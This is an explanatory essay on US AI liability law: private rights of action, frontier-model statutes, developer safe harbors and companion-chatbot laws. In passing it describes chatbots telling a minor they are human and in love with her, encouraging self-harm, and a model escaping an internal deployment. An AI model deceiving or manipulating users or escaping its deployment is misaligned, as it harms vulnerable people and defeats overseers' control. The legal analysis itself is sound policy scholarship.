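# Private lawsuits to enforce AI laws, and developers' liability when others misuse their models

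## What a private right to sue is, and how a legislature builds one

A private right of action is a right that a law gives private people to sue whoever breaks it. Many laws give no such right and rely on public enforcement, in which a state body, usually a state attorney general in the United States, investigates and brings the case. American legislatures now face this choice in artificial intelligence. They have passed laws on companion chatbots, sexual deepfakes and the most powerful AI models, and they have disagreed about whether an injured person may sue or must wait for an official to act. A related dispute is whether a developer, the company that trains a model and releases it or offers access to it, should pay when somebody else uses the model to hurt a third person. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked 210 state bills affecting private companies' AI in 2025.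 About a quarter of the bills that would bind industry directly dealt mainly with legal responsibility, including both bills that would shield companies from it and bills that would expose them to it.

The political scientist Sean Farhang reports in *Legislating for Litigation* that 67 percent of the civil actions filed in U.S. federal trial courts in 2017 were based on a statute, and that private parties brought over 95 percent of those. He argues that from the late 1960s, Democratic Congresses facing Republican presidents wrote private suits into statutes because they did not trust the executive branch to enforce them. The partisan pattern has since faded, and Burbank and Farhang's *A New (Republican) Litigation State?* (2021) found that by 2015–18 the two parties gave roughly equal support to bills that combine a private right to sue with payment of the winning plaintiff's lawyers. *Visible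 to the Court* (2026) found that individuals were the plaintiffs in about 44 percent of federal court opinions on AI disputes, and governments in about 6 percent.

Congress has assigned enforcement to agencies, to courts, and to combinations of the two. Under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, an aggrieved worker cannot start a lawsuit, and an administrative board decides the claim. The job discrimination rules of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 instead left orders for relief to the courts. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 combined agency rules with citizen suits, which a statute lets people bring whether or not the violation harmed them. The Constitution still requires a personal injury to sue in federal court, so fewer people can sue there than the statute's words suggest. Public enforcement does not require an AI statute. In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*,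 which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses, California is testing how far existing law reaches an AI company.

An injured person does not always need a statutory right to sue. Tort law, which state judges have mostly built up case by case, makes people pay for injuries they cause through carelessness and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by dangerously defective products. A manufacturer's duty of care already includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out. A statute adds certainty about the duty and often reduces what the injured person must prove. LSU Law Center's *Statutory Causes of Action* gives the example of a patient whom an emergency room wrongly transfers. The patient could sue for malpractice under state law, but a federal act lets the patient sue in federal court and simplifies the case. Goldberg and Hansen, in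 *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, argue that existing tort, consumer and discrimination law suffices for people whom AI has injured. Their argument is fair for a person with a large, provable loss, but much weaker for small losses spread over many people.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008) say in *law, public enforcement of* that whether victims make good enforcers depends largely on whether they know who injured them. Victims of accidents and broken contracts usually do, so private suits for damages make use of that knowledge. Victims of pollution and many crimes usually don't, so society needs investigators. Both situations arise with AI. A parent knows which chatbot a child was talking to, but a woman who finds a fake nude of herself online may not know who made it or with which model.

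### When the statute is silent

A legislature may set a duty without saying who can sue over a breach. American federal courts once readily allowed private suits in such cases. In *J. I. Case Co. v. Borak* (1964), the Supreme Court told judges to be alert to provide whatever remedies a statute's purpose required. The Court has since abandoned that approach, and the leading case is now *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001).

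Martha Sandoval challenged Alabama's policy of giving driver's license tests only in English. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids intentional discrimination by recipients of federal money, and a federal regulation under it also forbade practices with a discriminatory effect. Two lower courts ruled for her. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four without deciding whether the policy discriminated. It held that private people could sue over intentional discrimination but had no right to sue to enforce the regulation on effects. A court must find in the statute an intent to create both a private right and a private remedy. Without that intent, judges may not create a cause of action, "no matter how desirable that might be as a policy matter." The majority added that creating causes of action may be proper for common-law courts but not for federal ones. Justice Stevens objected in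 dissent that the majority was holding the Congress of 1964 to a later rule, and that the principles of interpretation accepted in 1964 presumed a private right wherever individual rights needed one for their protection.

That objection has no force for a statute drafted today. In June 2026 the Supreme Court tightened the rule again, by six votes to three, in *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2026). An activist investor had sued several funds under a provision of the Investment Company Act that, with exceptions, bars courts from refusing a party's request to cancel an unlawful contract. Justice Barrett read the provision as an instruction to judges about remedies, not a grant of rights to investors. Two other features of the act also counted against the investor. It gives a federal agency broad enforcement powers, and it expressly allows private suits under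 two other provisions, so Congress evidently knew how to write such a right when it wanted one. On this reasoning, a federal AI law that put an agency in charge and did not mention private suits would almost certainly allow none.

State courts apply their own rules to state statutes, and a statute that doesn't mention private suits leaves plaintiffs more room to sue there. They can base a claim under another law on a violation of the statute. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* describes how a lawyer might take New York's law on AI companions, which authorizes only the attorney general to sue, and plead a breach of it as a deceptive practice under the state's general consumer statute, or as a product defect. New York plaintiffs have had mixed success with the deceptive-practice approach. Maine's chatbot law does not specify who may sue but labels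 a violation an unfair trade practice, which the firm regards as close to an invitation to private plaintiffs. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 expressly barred private suits. Even a claim brought under another law can fail because the plaintiff has no remedy, since the penalties in the AI law go to the state. In a California case over misleading discount prices, a federal judge threw out the claim against the retailer Kohl's because every available measure of the shoppers' loss was legally unusable or came to zero.

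### What the drafter decides

A legislature that writes "a person may sue" has only begun to create a private right to sue. In *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States*, Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer (2011) call the rules that surround the right a "private enforcement regime" and argue that these rules largely determine how many suits follow.

The drafter first has to specify who can sue and who can be sued. New Hampshire's chatbot law, H.B. 143, lets a child, a parent or a "next friend" (an adult who sues on a child's behalf) sue the operator responsible for the chatbot, according to Law360's *2025 State AI Laws Expand Liability, Raise Insurance Risks*. "Operator" is the usual word in chatbot laws for a deployer, a company that builds a model into its own product or service. If a different company trained the model, a right to sue operators may not cover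 that company.

A legislature can also limit the right to some of a law's duties. A model chatbot bill from the privacy advocacy group EPIC (2026) lets people sue over violations of its privacy, data security and disclosure rules, and also lets regulators enforce the law. Limiting the right this way lets a legislature leave to officials the duties that it thinks need their judgment, such as a company's duty to test its product's safety adequately.

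A state legislature has less control over the injury requirement than over its other choices. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake in the case, and the Supreme Court reads Article III of the Constitution to require concrete harm. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016) it said that a bare procedural violation without such harm is not enough, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) it applied the requirement to every class member who seeks damages. Article III does not bind state courts, so a state can let people sue in its own courts over a violation that caused them no concrete harm, unless its own constitution or case law prevents it. Goldberg and Hansen regard this as the main opening for abusive suits.

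A legislature also decides what a plaintiff can recover. Alston & Bird (2026) reports that consumers in Washington and Oregon can recover actual damages for harm from an AI companion, which means proving how much they lost. Statutory damages don't require that proof, because the law fixes a sum for each violation. New Hampshire's start at $1,000. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* describes a chatbot bill that would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation, give them one year to sue, and reserve punitive damages for the state. A legislature can also limit the remedy to an injunction, a court order to stop the violation. An injunction may fix the product, but it produces no award from which a lawyer working for a share could be paid.

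Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Zemans, in *Fee Shifting and the Implementation of Public Policy*, treats this rule as one factor in whether people use the rights they have on paper. With fee shifting, a losing defendant pays the winning plaintiff's lawyers, but a losing plaintiff still does not pay the defendant's. In England the loser generally pays the winner's lawyers, which makes a doubtful claim risky to bring. California's chatbot law provides for fee shifting, while New Hampshire's does not expressly do so.

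Some statutes require a step before a person can sue. Under California's consumer privacy act, a person who wants statutory damages after a data breach must first give the business 30 days' written notice, and the business doesn't owe those damages if it actually cures the violation in that time. Cure periods work well for violations a business can fix, such as a missing disclosure, but badly when someone has died. Other laws give a government agency a role in the suit. A whistleblower who sues under the federal False Claims Act must notify the government, which may take over the case. Engstrom describes growing academic support for going further and letting agencies decide which private suits should proceed.

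Last, the legislature can allow or forbid class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A state's ban may not apply in federal court. In *Shady Grove v. Allstate* (2010), the Supreme Court let a class action proceed under the federal rules even though New York law barred class actions for statutory penalties.

### Developer, deployer, user, victim

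Suppose a company, the developer, trains a model that can imitate any voice from a short recording. A second company, the deployer, builds the model into an app for dubbing videos. A user pays for the app, feeds it clips of a young man from social media, and calls the young man's grandmother in his voice, begging for bail money. She sends $9,000. This is third-party misuse, because someone other than the developer used the model to harm a stranger.

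Her claim against the user is legally the easiest but probably worthless, since she may never find him and he may have spent the money. The deployer has funds and had some control, because it could have demanded proof that the young man consented. The developer is the furthest removed from the crime. Goldberg and Hansen stress that developers and deployers have little control over how others modify or misuse a model once it is in circulation, particularly if it is open-source. How far this excuses a developer depends on how it released the model. It can refuse requests and close accounts if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has published the model for download. Either way, the grandmother must persuade a court that a design choice made long before the call was a cause of her loss, even though a criminal acted in between.

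The grandmother is less likely than the app's own customers to be kept out of court. Terms of service commonly contain an arbitration clause, which requires customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, usually alone rather than as part of a class. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), courts have generally enforced these clauses even when they rule out class claims. Bornstein (2019) counts mandatory arbitration, along with stricter class action doctrine and pleading standards, among the changes that have reshaped private enforcers' access to the federal courts. So even if a statute gives chatbot users a generous right to sue, they may have to use it in arbitration. But the grandmother never opened the app or accepted its terms, and a contract normally binds only those who agree to it. Courts make narrow exceptions, for instance when an outsider sues to enforce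 the contract itself, which a fraud victim does not do.

Arbitration can be expensive for companies too. Frankfurt Kurnit warns that administrative fees can "run amok" when thousands of customers file separate claims at once.

### When a suit pays, and when it deters

A person who cares only about money sues when the chance of winning, multiplied by the award, exceeds the cost of the suit. In most private disputes, the public has little reason to care if this calculation leads someone to drop a claim. But Congress added fee shifting to civil rights law because the public has an interest in enforcing those rights beyond what a case is worth to one plaintiff, as Justice Brennan explained in an opinion that Burbank and colleagues quote.

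Whether the prospect of suits deters a company depends on how much it expects to pay. Let *h* be the harm and *p* the chance that the company is held liable. Polinsky and Shavell show that the right fine is *h*/*p*. The company then expects to pay *p* × (*h*/*p*) = *h*, so it goes ahead only if its gain exceeds the harm. Jeremy Bentham had the idea in 1789. If imposing the fine costs the public something, that cost is added to the fine. In an earlier paper, Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter who does $10,000 of harm and has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If the fine costs $3,000 to impose, it should be $20,000 plus $3,000, or $23,000. The formula assumes that the company is risk-neutral and can afford to pay.

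Suppose an AI product unlawfully costs each of 50,000 people $200, or $10 million in all. Suppose also that a suit has a 60 percent chance of winning and costs $5,000 to bring individually or $2 million as a class action. Where the law provides statutory damages, they are $1,000 per person instead of $200.

| Who sues, and for what | Expected recovery | Cost of suing | Does the suit pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
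| One person, actual damages | $120 | $5,000 | No |
| One person, statutory damages | $600 | $5,000 | No |
| One person, statutory damages and fee shifting | $3,600 | $5,000 | No |
| Class, actual damages | $6 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Class, statutory damages | $30 million | $2 million | Yes |
| Class, statutory damages and fee shifting | $31.2 million | $2 million | Yes |

In the first three rows, the company has done $10 million of harm and expects to pay nothing. Fee shifting does help individuals with strong cases. If statutory damages are also available, a person suing alone can expect to gain money when the chance of winning is above 83 percent. With only the $200 at stake, the chance must be above 96 percent. If 2,000 people sued separately with both statutory damages and fee shifting, and each had a 90 percent chance of winning, the company could expect to pay $10.8 million,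 including $9 million for their lawyers.

The class action changes the result most, though the lawyer, not the plaintiff, now usually calculates whether suing is worthwhile. If the lawyer gets one third of the award, the expected fee is $2 million in a class suit for actual damages, which only covers the cost, and $10 million in one for statutory damages. Goldberg and Hansen's best argument is that a company facing a class suit may settle a case it would probably have won. If it has a 10 percent chance of losing a $50 million claim, its expected loss is $5 million before it pays its own lawyers.

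Whether $1,000 per person is too much depends on what share of violations lead to a suit, which nobody in the legislature knows. If all of them do, the formula gives about $333 per person, and statutory damages of $1,000 make the company expect to pay three times the harm. If only one violation in five is discovered, the chance of liability falls to 12 percent and the formula's figure rises to about $1,667. At $1,000, the company would then expect to pay $6 million for $10 million of harm.

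## Frontier-model laws that leave enforcement to the state

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, but none lets an injured person sue over a violation. All three cover "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and put most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage, for instance because a model gave a user expert help with a biological weapon.

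Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state recovers penalties in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General." The bill does not mention private suits over its safety rules. In *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010), the California Supreme Court held that courts may infer a private right to sue only from clear signs that the legislature intended one. SB 53 contains no clear signs that the legislature intended to let victims sue.

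New York and Illinois legislators explicitly ruled out private suits. The penalty section of New York's RAISE Act, on the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) page, forbids reading the act to "establish, authorize or create a private right of action." SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, reserves penalty suits "exclusively" to the attorney general. It also contains a similar bar on private suits, which lawmakers added by amendment, according to the Daily Herald.

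| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
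| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Text on private suits by victims | None | Denies a right | Denies a right |

In New York and Illinois, a state office can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement.

These penalties are reasonable for a late report but tiny compared with the harm a catastrophe would cause. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic, whereas under Polinsky and Shavell's formula the fine should be at least as large as the harm. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). All three laws forbid any frontier developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses do not cover developers with less than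 $500 million in revenue.

Each law preserves existing remedies, so victims can still bring whatever tort claims they have. Any large payment for carelessness with a frontier model would probably have to come from those claims.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. The attorney general would have enforced that duty. The penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their cost and size rather than by the risks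 of their uses. He signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, exactly a year later.

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 gave victims a right to sue over a violation. SB 1047 included a statutory duty of care, which victims' lawyers could have cited in ordinary negligence suits, but SB 53 dropped it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) describes SB 1047 as a plan to police customers' misuse through negligence liability, with judges and juries defining the standard of care. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its findings. Its binding sections require companies to produce documents, file reports and follow a plan they write themselves.

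SB 53 does let one private group sue, the employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer punishes such an employee for warning the authorities or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, the employee can seek damages, an injunction and attorneys' fees, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Once the employee shows that the warning probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the warning. An injunction stays in force while the company appeals.

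Employees are well placed to help enforce these laws, because outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer followed its framework. California, for example, exempts incident reports from its public records act. But an employee's suit is about retaliation, so an employee who wins gets compensation or a job back, and the attorney general still decides whether to penalize the safety violation.

Illinois forbids the same kind of retaliation. SB 315 does not let individuals sue over violations of the act itself, so employees must sue under a separate statute, the state's Whistleblower Act, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists among the laws the bill amends. New York's amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on general labor law.

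Two broader state AI laws also exclude private suits. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. Opponents challenged its constitutionality in federal court, the U.S. Department of Justice joined them, and a court order paused enforcement, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). On May 14, 2026, the governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act's duty of care and impact assessments with notice and disclosure rules. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

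The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, also gives enforcement to the attorney general and expressly denies a private right of action. A company has 60 days to cure a violation and faces a penalty of up to $200,000 for one it cannot cure. If another person uses a company's system in a way that the act prohibits, the company is not liable under the act for that use.

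### The argument over private suits

Goldberg and Hansen object to private enforcement mainly because of who decides which cases to bring. An attorney general can ignore a trivial violation, but a lawyer who keeps part of the award has a reason to pursue it. Goldberg and Hansen say that earlier private rights of action led to expensive litigation over technical breaches that hurt nobody, and to settlements that mostly paid lawyers. They repeat critics' description of such cases as "vigilante actions."

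Engine, which speaks for startups, worries most about the cost of defense. It argues that Oregon's chatbot law, which lets individuals sue, will raise costs and invite bad-faith claims against small companies. If a startup would spend $300,000 to win at trial, paying $100,000 to settle a baseless claim saves it money, but the settlement may attract more claims. Engine also complains that a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations. Private suits could make these obligations less consistent, since judges in each state may interpret the same duty differently until an appeals court settles the question. Ball adds that the first real standards for frontier AI would come from "judges and juries with no particular expertise on the topic."

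The argument about small firms hardly applies to the frontier laws, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Engine responds that rules for the largest models still affect the startups that build on them. The rules do affect the prices and contract terms those startups face, but a right to sue large developers would not make a startup a defendant.

Supporters of private suits point to the limits of having one enforcer. An attorney general's office has a fixed budget and many other laws to enforce, and it may never get to a violation that injured only a few people. The attorney general is also a politician, whom a rich industry can court or campaign against. Penalties don't compensate the people who were injured. Illinois, for example, puts the penalties collected under SB 315 into a fund of the attorney general's office.

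*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model bill by EPIC and two partner groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. It would let users, the attorney general, district attorneys and cities sue, so that a case can go ahead if one official declines it. Winters, Williams and Bouffard justify liability by comparing a chatbot to a phone charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. A chatbot provider would be liable for injuries to users even if it had taken all reasonable care.

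Goldberg and Hansen reply that state officials already have the tools they need, since fraud and unfair practices are unlawful with or without AI. They do not object to suits by people who have suffered a real injury. The two sides disagree about whether people who cannot prove a loss should be able to sue. Winters and colleagues would declare every violation of their privacy and disclosure rules an injury in itself. Because of *TransUnion*, that declaration would help plaintiffs mainly in state courts.

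The model bill's damages rules partly address the fear of runaway awards. A user could claim $5,000 for each privacy violation, but only $5,000 in total for missing notices. The bill requires a notice every hour, so without that cap, ten hours of conversation with no notice could cost a provider $50,000 or more. Even with the cap, 100,000 users who never saw a notice could together claim $500 million without having lost any money, and Goldberg and Hansen's objection is strong in that case. The bill also does little for victims of third-party misuse. Its express right to sue and its rule of liability without fault cover only users, so a stranger harmed by a user would still depend mostly on ordinary tort law.

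Public enforcement makes sense when a company publishes a report late, since no particular person is worse off. The case for a private right to sue is much stronger when a company ignores its own safety framework and people die as a result. The victims' families have been harmed and have a reason to investigate, and compensating them would not reward lawsuits over technical violations. None of the three legislatures treated these two kinds of violation differently when deciding who could sue.

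### Using a violation in another lawsuit

A victim can still try to use the violation as evidence in a negligence suit. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself count as carelessness, so the plaintiff doesn't have to argue about what a reasonable company would have done. California presumes negligence if the defendant violated a law, the violation caused the injury, the injury came from the kind of event the law aims to prevent, and the victim belongs to the group the law protects. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it acted as a prudent person who wanted to obey the law would have. In New York, breach of a specific duty in a state statute generally establishes negligence, while in Illinois it is only evidence of negligence, which the defendant can rebut.

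Courts refuse to apply the doctrine when the harm is not the kind the legislature meant to prevent. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost because the law required pens to stop disease from spreading. Courts also refuse when the duty is administrative. In *Talley v. Danek Medical* (1999), a patient with a spinal implant argued that its maker had lacked federal approval to market the device for that use. A federal appeals court, applying Virginia law, held that a duty to get approval, obtain a license or file a report does not set a standard of care.

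That reasoning would probably defeat a claim based on a developer's failure to publish a transparency report. A claim that a developer violated its own framework has a better basis. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each model can help make biological weapons before releasing it. The developer skips the test, and a user makes a weapon with the model's help. SB 53 requires compliance with the framework, and a biological attack is the kind of event the law addresses. The developer would answer that it set the standard itself and the legislature did not. In New York and Illinois, it could add that the suit is in effect a private action that the law forbids, while the plaintiff would point to the clause that preserves existing remedies. Courts there have not decided the question, because nobody can violate those laws until 2027. If plaintiffs win this way, developers will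 have a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

Even if carelessness is presumed, the victims would also have to prove causation, by showing that the test would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have acted on it. The RAISE Act expressly allows a large developer to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. California's AB 316 bars a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, Alston & Bird note, but a developer can still blame the user.

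The other indirect route is to sue under a general consumer statute and base the claim on the violation. Section 349 of New York's General Business Law lets a person injured by a deceptive practice recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater, and a judge can raise the award to as much as $1,000 if the defendant acted willfully or knowingly. A 2025 bill would originally have let private people sue over unfair and abusive practices too and added statutory damages of $1,000. Legislators removed both provisions before passing it, according to Inside Class Actions' *New York Passes the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2025). An amendment of March 2026 confirmed that only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive practices, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026).

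A private plaintiff therefore has to show deception. A developer that falsely tells customers it has tested a model may have deceived them, but failing to report an incident to the state does not by itself deceive consumers. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), furniture buyers argued that a term in their protection plan violated another section of the General Business Law, one that only officials could enforce. New York's highest court held that this violation could not by itself support a claim under Section 349. Private plaintiffs must also show that the conduct was "consumer-oriented," which HSF Kramer (2026) explains as affecting consumers broadly, so a dispute over a single contract usually does not qualify. A stranger injured by a user must also connect her injury to safety claims she probably never read. California's Unfair Competition Law gives private plaintiffs much more room to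 base claims on violations of other laws, but only if they have lost money or property.

### Shielding developers from suits over misuse

Some proposals would take away claims that victims already have. Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and audit developers against them every year. A developer that chose to be certified by one of these organizations would get a safe harbor from all tort liability for harm that other people do with its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The commission could revoke an organization's license, which would at once end the protection of every developer that organization had certified. This is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient organization.

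Ball expects AI to become a foundation for other activity, as telephone service and electricity are. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, he observes, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. Negligence law normally limits a company's liability to foreseeable harm, but he argues that almost any human wrong is a foreseeable use of intelligence, so that limit would disappear. Ball also expects plaintiffs to pursue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, a Chinese startup's AI agent that ran partly on a model from the American developer Anthropic. If a business had hurt someone with Manus, he argues, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, whatever its share of the blame.

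The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because a telephone company carries whatever the caller says, while a model composes the answer and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball's point about foreseeability is stronger, but courts also consider what precautions were reasonable, which limits liability even when the harm was easy to predict.

The plan does not address compensation. Ball criticizes tort law because only about half of the money awarded reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays people who give up an ordinary lawsuit, and his plan includes no such fund. The grandmother who lost $9,000 to a cloned voice would have no tort claim against a certified developer that was merely careless. Ball also offers versions that would protect developers less. The safe harbor could cover only smaller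 incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage, or certification could create a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to rebut.

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, followed a similar design. In an early version, private organizations approved by the attorney general would have certified models, and certification would have given the developer a defense against claims for personal injury and property damage. A 2026 Virginia law, HB 797, only directs a state commission to study independent organizations that would assess AI systems.

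The broadest liability shield was in a 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed SB 3444, while Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

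The threshold has the strange result that a careless developer whose model helped a terrorist injure 99 people could still owe the victims damages, but would owe nothing if the terrorist injured 100. Ball's softer version would instead protect developers in small incidents and restore liability in large ones. He would also keep developers liable when a model escapes from an internal deployment and harms people, whereas SB 3444 could have shielded them in that case too.

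Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told WIRED that 90 percent of Illinois residents in its poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability (reproduced in Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). An advocacy group's poll with such a blunt question is weak evidence, but Wisor's forecast that SB 3444 had little chance of passing looks sound. Senate leaders sent the bill to a committee on February 18, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) showed no further action by April. In May, legislators passed SB 315, which preserves existing remedies and had the support of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

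## Chatbot laws that let users and families sue

California left enforcement of its frontier-model law to the attorney general, but it lets individuals sue over companion chatbots, which are programs that remember earlier conversations and simulate a friendship or romance. Its SB 243 requires companies to tell users they are talking to software if they might think they are talking to a person, and to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Oregon and Washington passed similar laws in March 2026. In September California added SB 1119, or "Adam's Law," in memory of Adam Raine, who took his own life at 16 after conversations with a chatbot. New Hampshire's and Tennessee's laws give families much less than early reports suggested, though both states often appear in lists of those that allow such lawsuits.

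| Law | Who can sue | Whom | Injury required | Sum | Plaintiff's legal fees | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Any injured person | Operator | Injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes | January 1, 2026 |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Any injured individual | Operator | Loss of money or property, or other injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | If the court agrees | January 1, 2027 |
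| Washington HB 2225 | Any injured person | Operator | Injury to business or property | Actual damages; a judge can triple them, with a $25,000 cap | Yes | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | A child, or a parent for the child | Operator | Actual harm: over $1,000 if financial, serious distress if emotional | Actual damages | Yes | Most duties from July 1, 2027 |
| New Hampshire HB 143 | Attorney general only | Owner or operator | Harm to a child | Actual damages, at least $1,000 per violation | Not mentioned | January 1, 2026 |
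| Tennessee SB 1580 | Any person with a financial loss | Developer or deployer | Loss of money or property | Actual damages | If the court agrees | July 1, 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1493 and SB 1700 | Nobody | Nobody | None | None | None | Both acts only order studies |

### What New Hampshire and Tennessee enacted

New Hampshire's law gives the attorney general "the sole right of action," according to the enacted section in the New Hampshire General Court's *Enforcement Action for Solicitation of Children Through Responsive Generative Communication*. The bill's title, reproduced in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB143 (2025) Detail* (2025), had included "a private right of action," and Law360 described the law as letting families sue. The section also makes the company liable to the child, a parent or a next friend for at least $1,000 per violation, though the family cannot go to court to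 collect it. The attorney general presumably has to sue for damages on the child's behalf, and must first give the company 90 days to fix the problem.

Even the attorney general will find the law hard to use. A company violates it only if it knows, when it directs a message to a child, that the message is meant to encourage something on a short list, such as self-harm, drug use or a violent crime. Prosecutors will seldom be able to prove that knowledge, because no one at the company reads a chatbot's replies before it sends them.

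Tennessee's SB 1493 attracted attention for proposing damages of $150,000. The introduced text, which PPC Land (2026) published, let an injured individual claim that sum instead of actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A court could also have ordered the company to stop operating the system until it corrected the violation. The bill would have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI to encourage suicide, among other things. None of these provisions became law. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026), legislators amended the bill on April 23, 2026, and the act the governor signed on May 22 only requires a study by TACIR, a state advisory commission. The same happened to SB 1700, which would have let users and parents seek actual and punitive damages, according to LegiList's *SB 1700* (2026).

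TACIR's *Research Plan* (2026) identifies Tennessee's SB 1580 as the only chatbot bill of the session that passed with its substance intact. It forbids anyone who develops or deploys an AI system from advertising that the system is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act, which lets people who lose money or property sue. Baker Donelson's *Tennessee Consumer Protection Act Limited to Individual Actions* (2008) explains that the state's supreme court held that they can sue only individually. A woman who paid $15 a month for a chatbot that its maker advertised as a therapist could therefore claim perhaps $180 for a year, and no lawyer would take her case without the prospect of a judge awarding fees.

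### Three ways to write the right

The other four laws follow three designs, and a law's design can matter more to a family than the duties it lists. Suppose a companion app tells a 15-year-old girl that it is human and in love with her, and persuades her to spend $40 on virtual gifts. The operator knows her age and has done nothing to prevent this. When she learns the truth, she becomes seriously distressed, and her parents pay $2,400 for therapy.

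Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), the girl could claim the greater of $1,000 per violation or her actual damages, which are $2,440 plus whatever a jury awards for distress. The $1,000 minimum matters most when the harm is real but hard to price. If she had suffered a few miserable weeks and never seen a therapist, she could still claim at least $1,000. California's SB 243 has the same formula. But Oregon's law does not provide for enforcement by the attorney general, as Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out, so a violation that injures nobody, such as failing to publish the required annual report, may have no consequences.

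SB 1119 requires actual harm and sets no minimum award. Under the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, the girl could recover for the therapy and the gifts, and for her distress if a court found it serious. The law also divides its duties between private and public enforcers. Families can sue over the rules closest to the child:

- the crisis protocol
- usage reminders and similar safeguards
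- default settings, such as a limit of two hours a day
- notices that the chatbot is an AI
- reasonable measures against harmful outputs, such as encouraging self-harm or expressing romantic interest

Only public prosecutors can sue over risk assessments, audits and the sale of children's data. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Reserving these claims for prosecutors roughly separates breaches of procedure from breaches that hurt someone, a distinction the frontier laws do not make.

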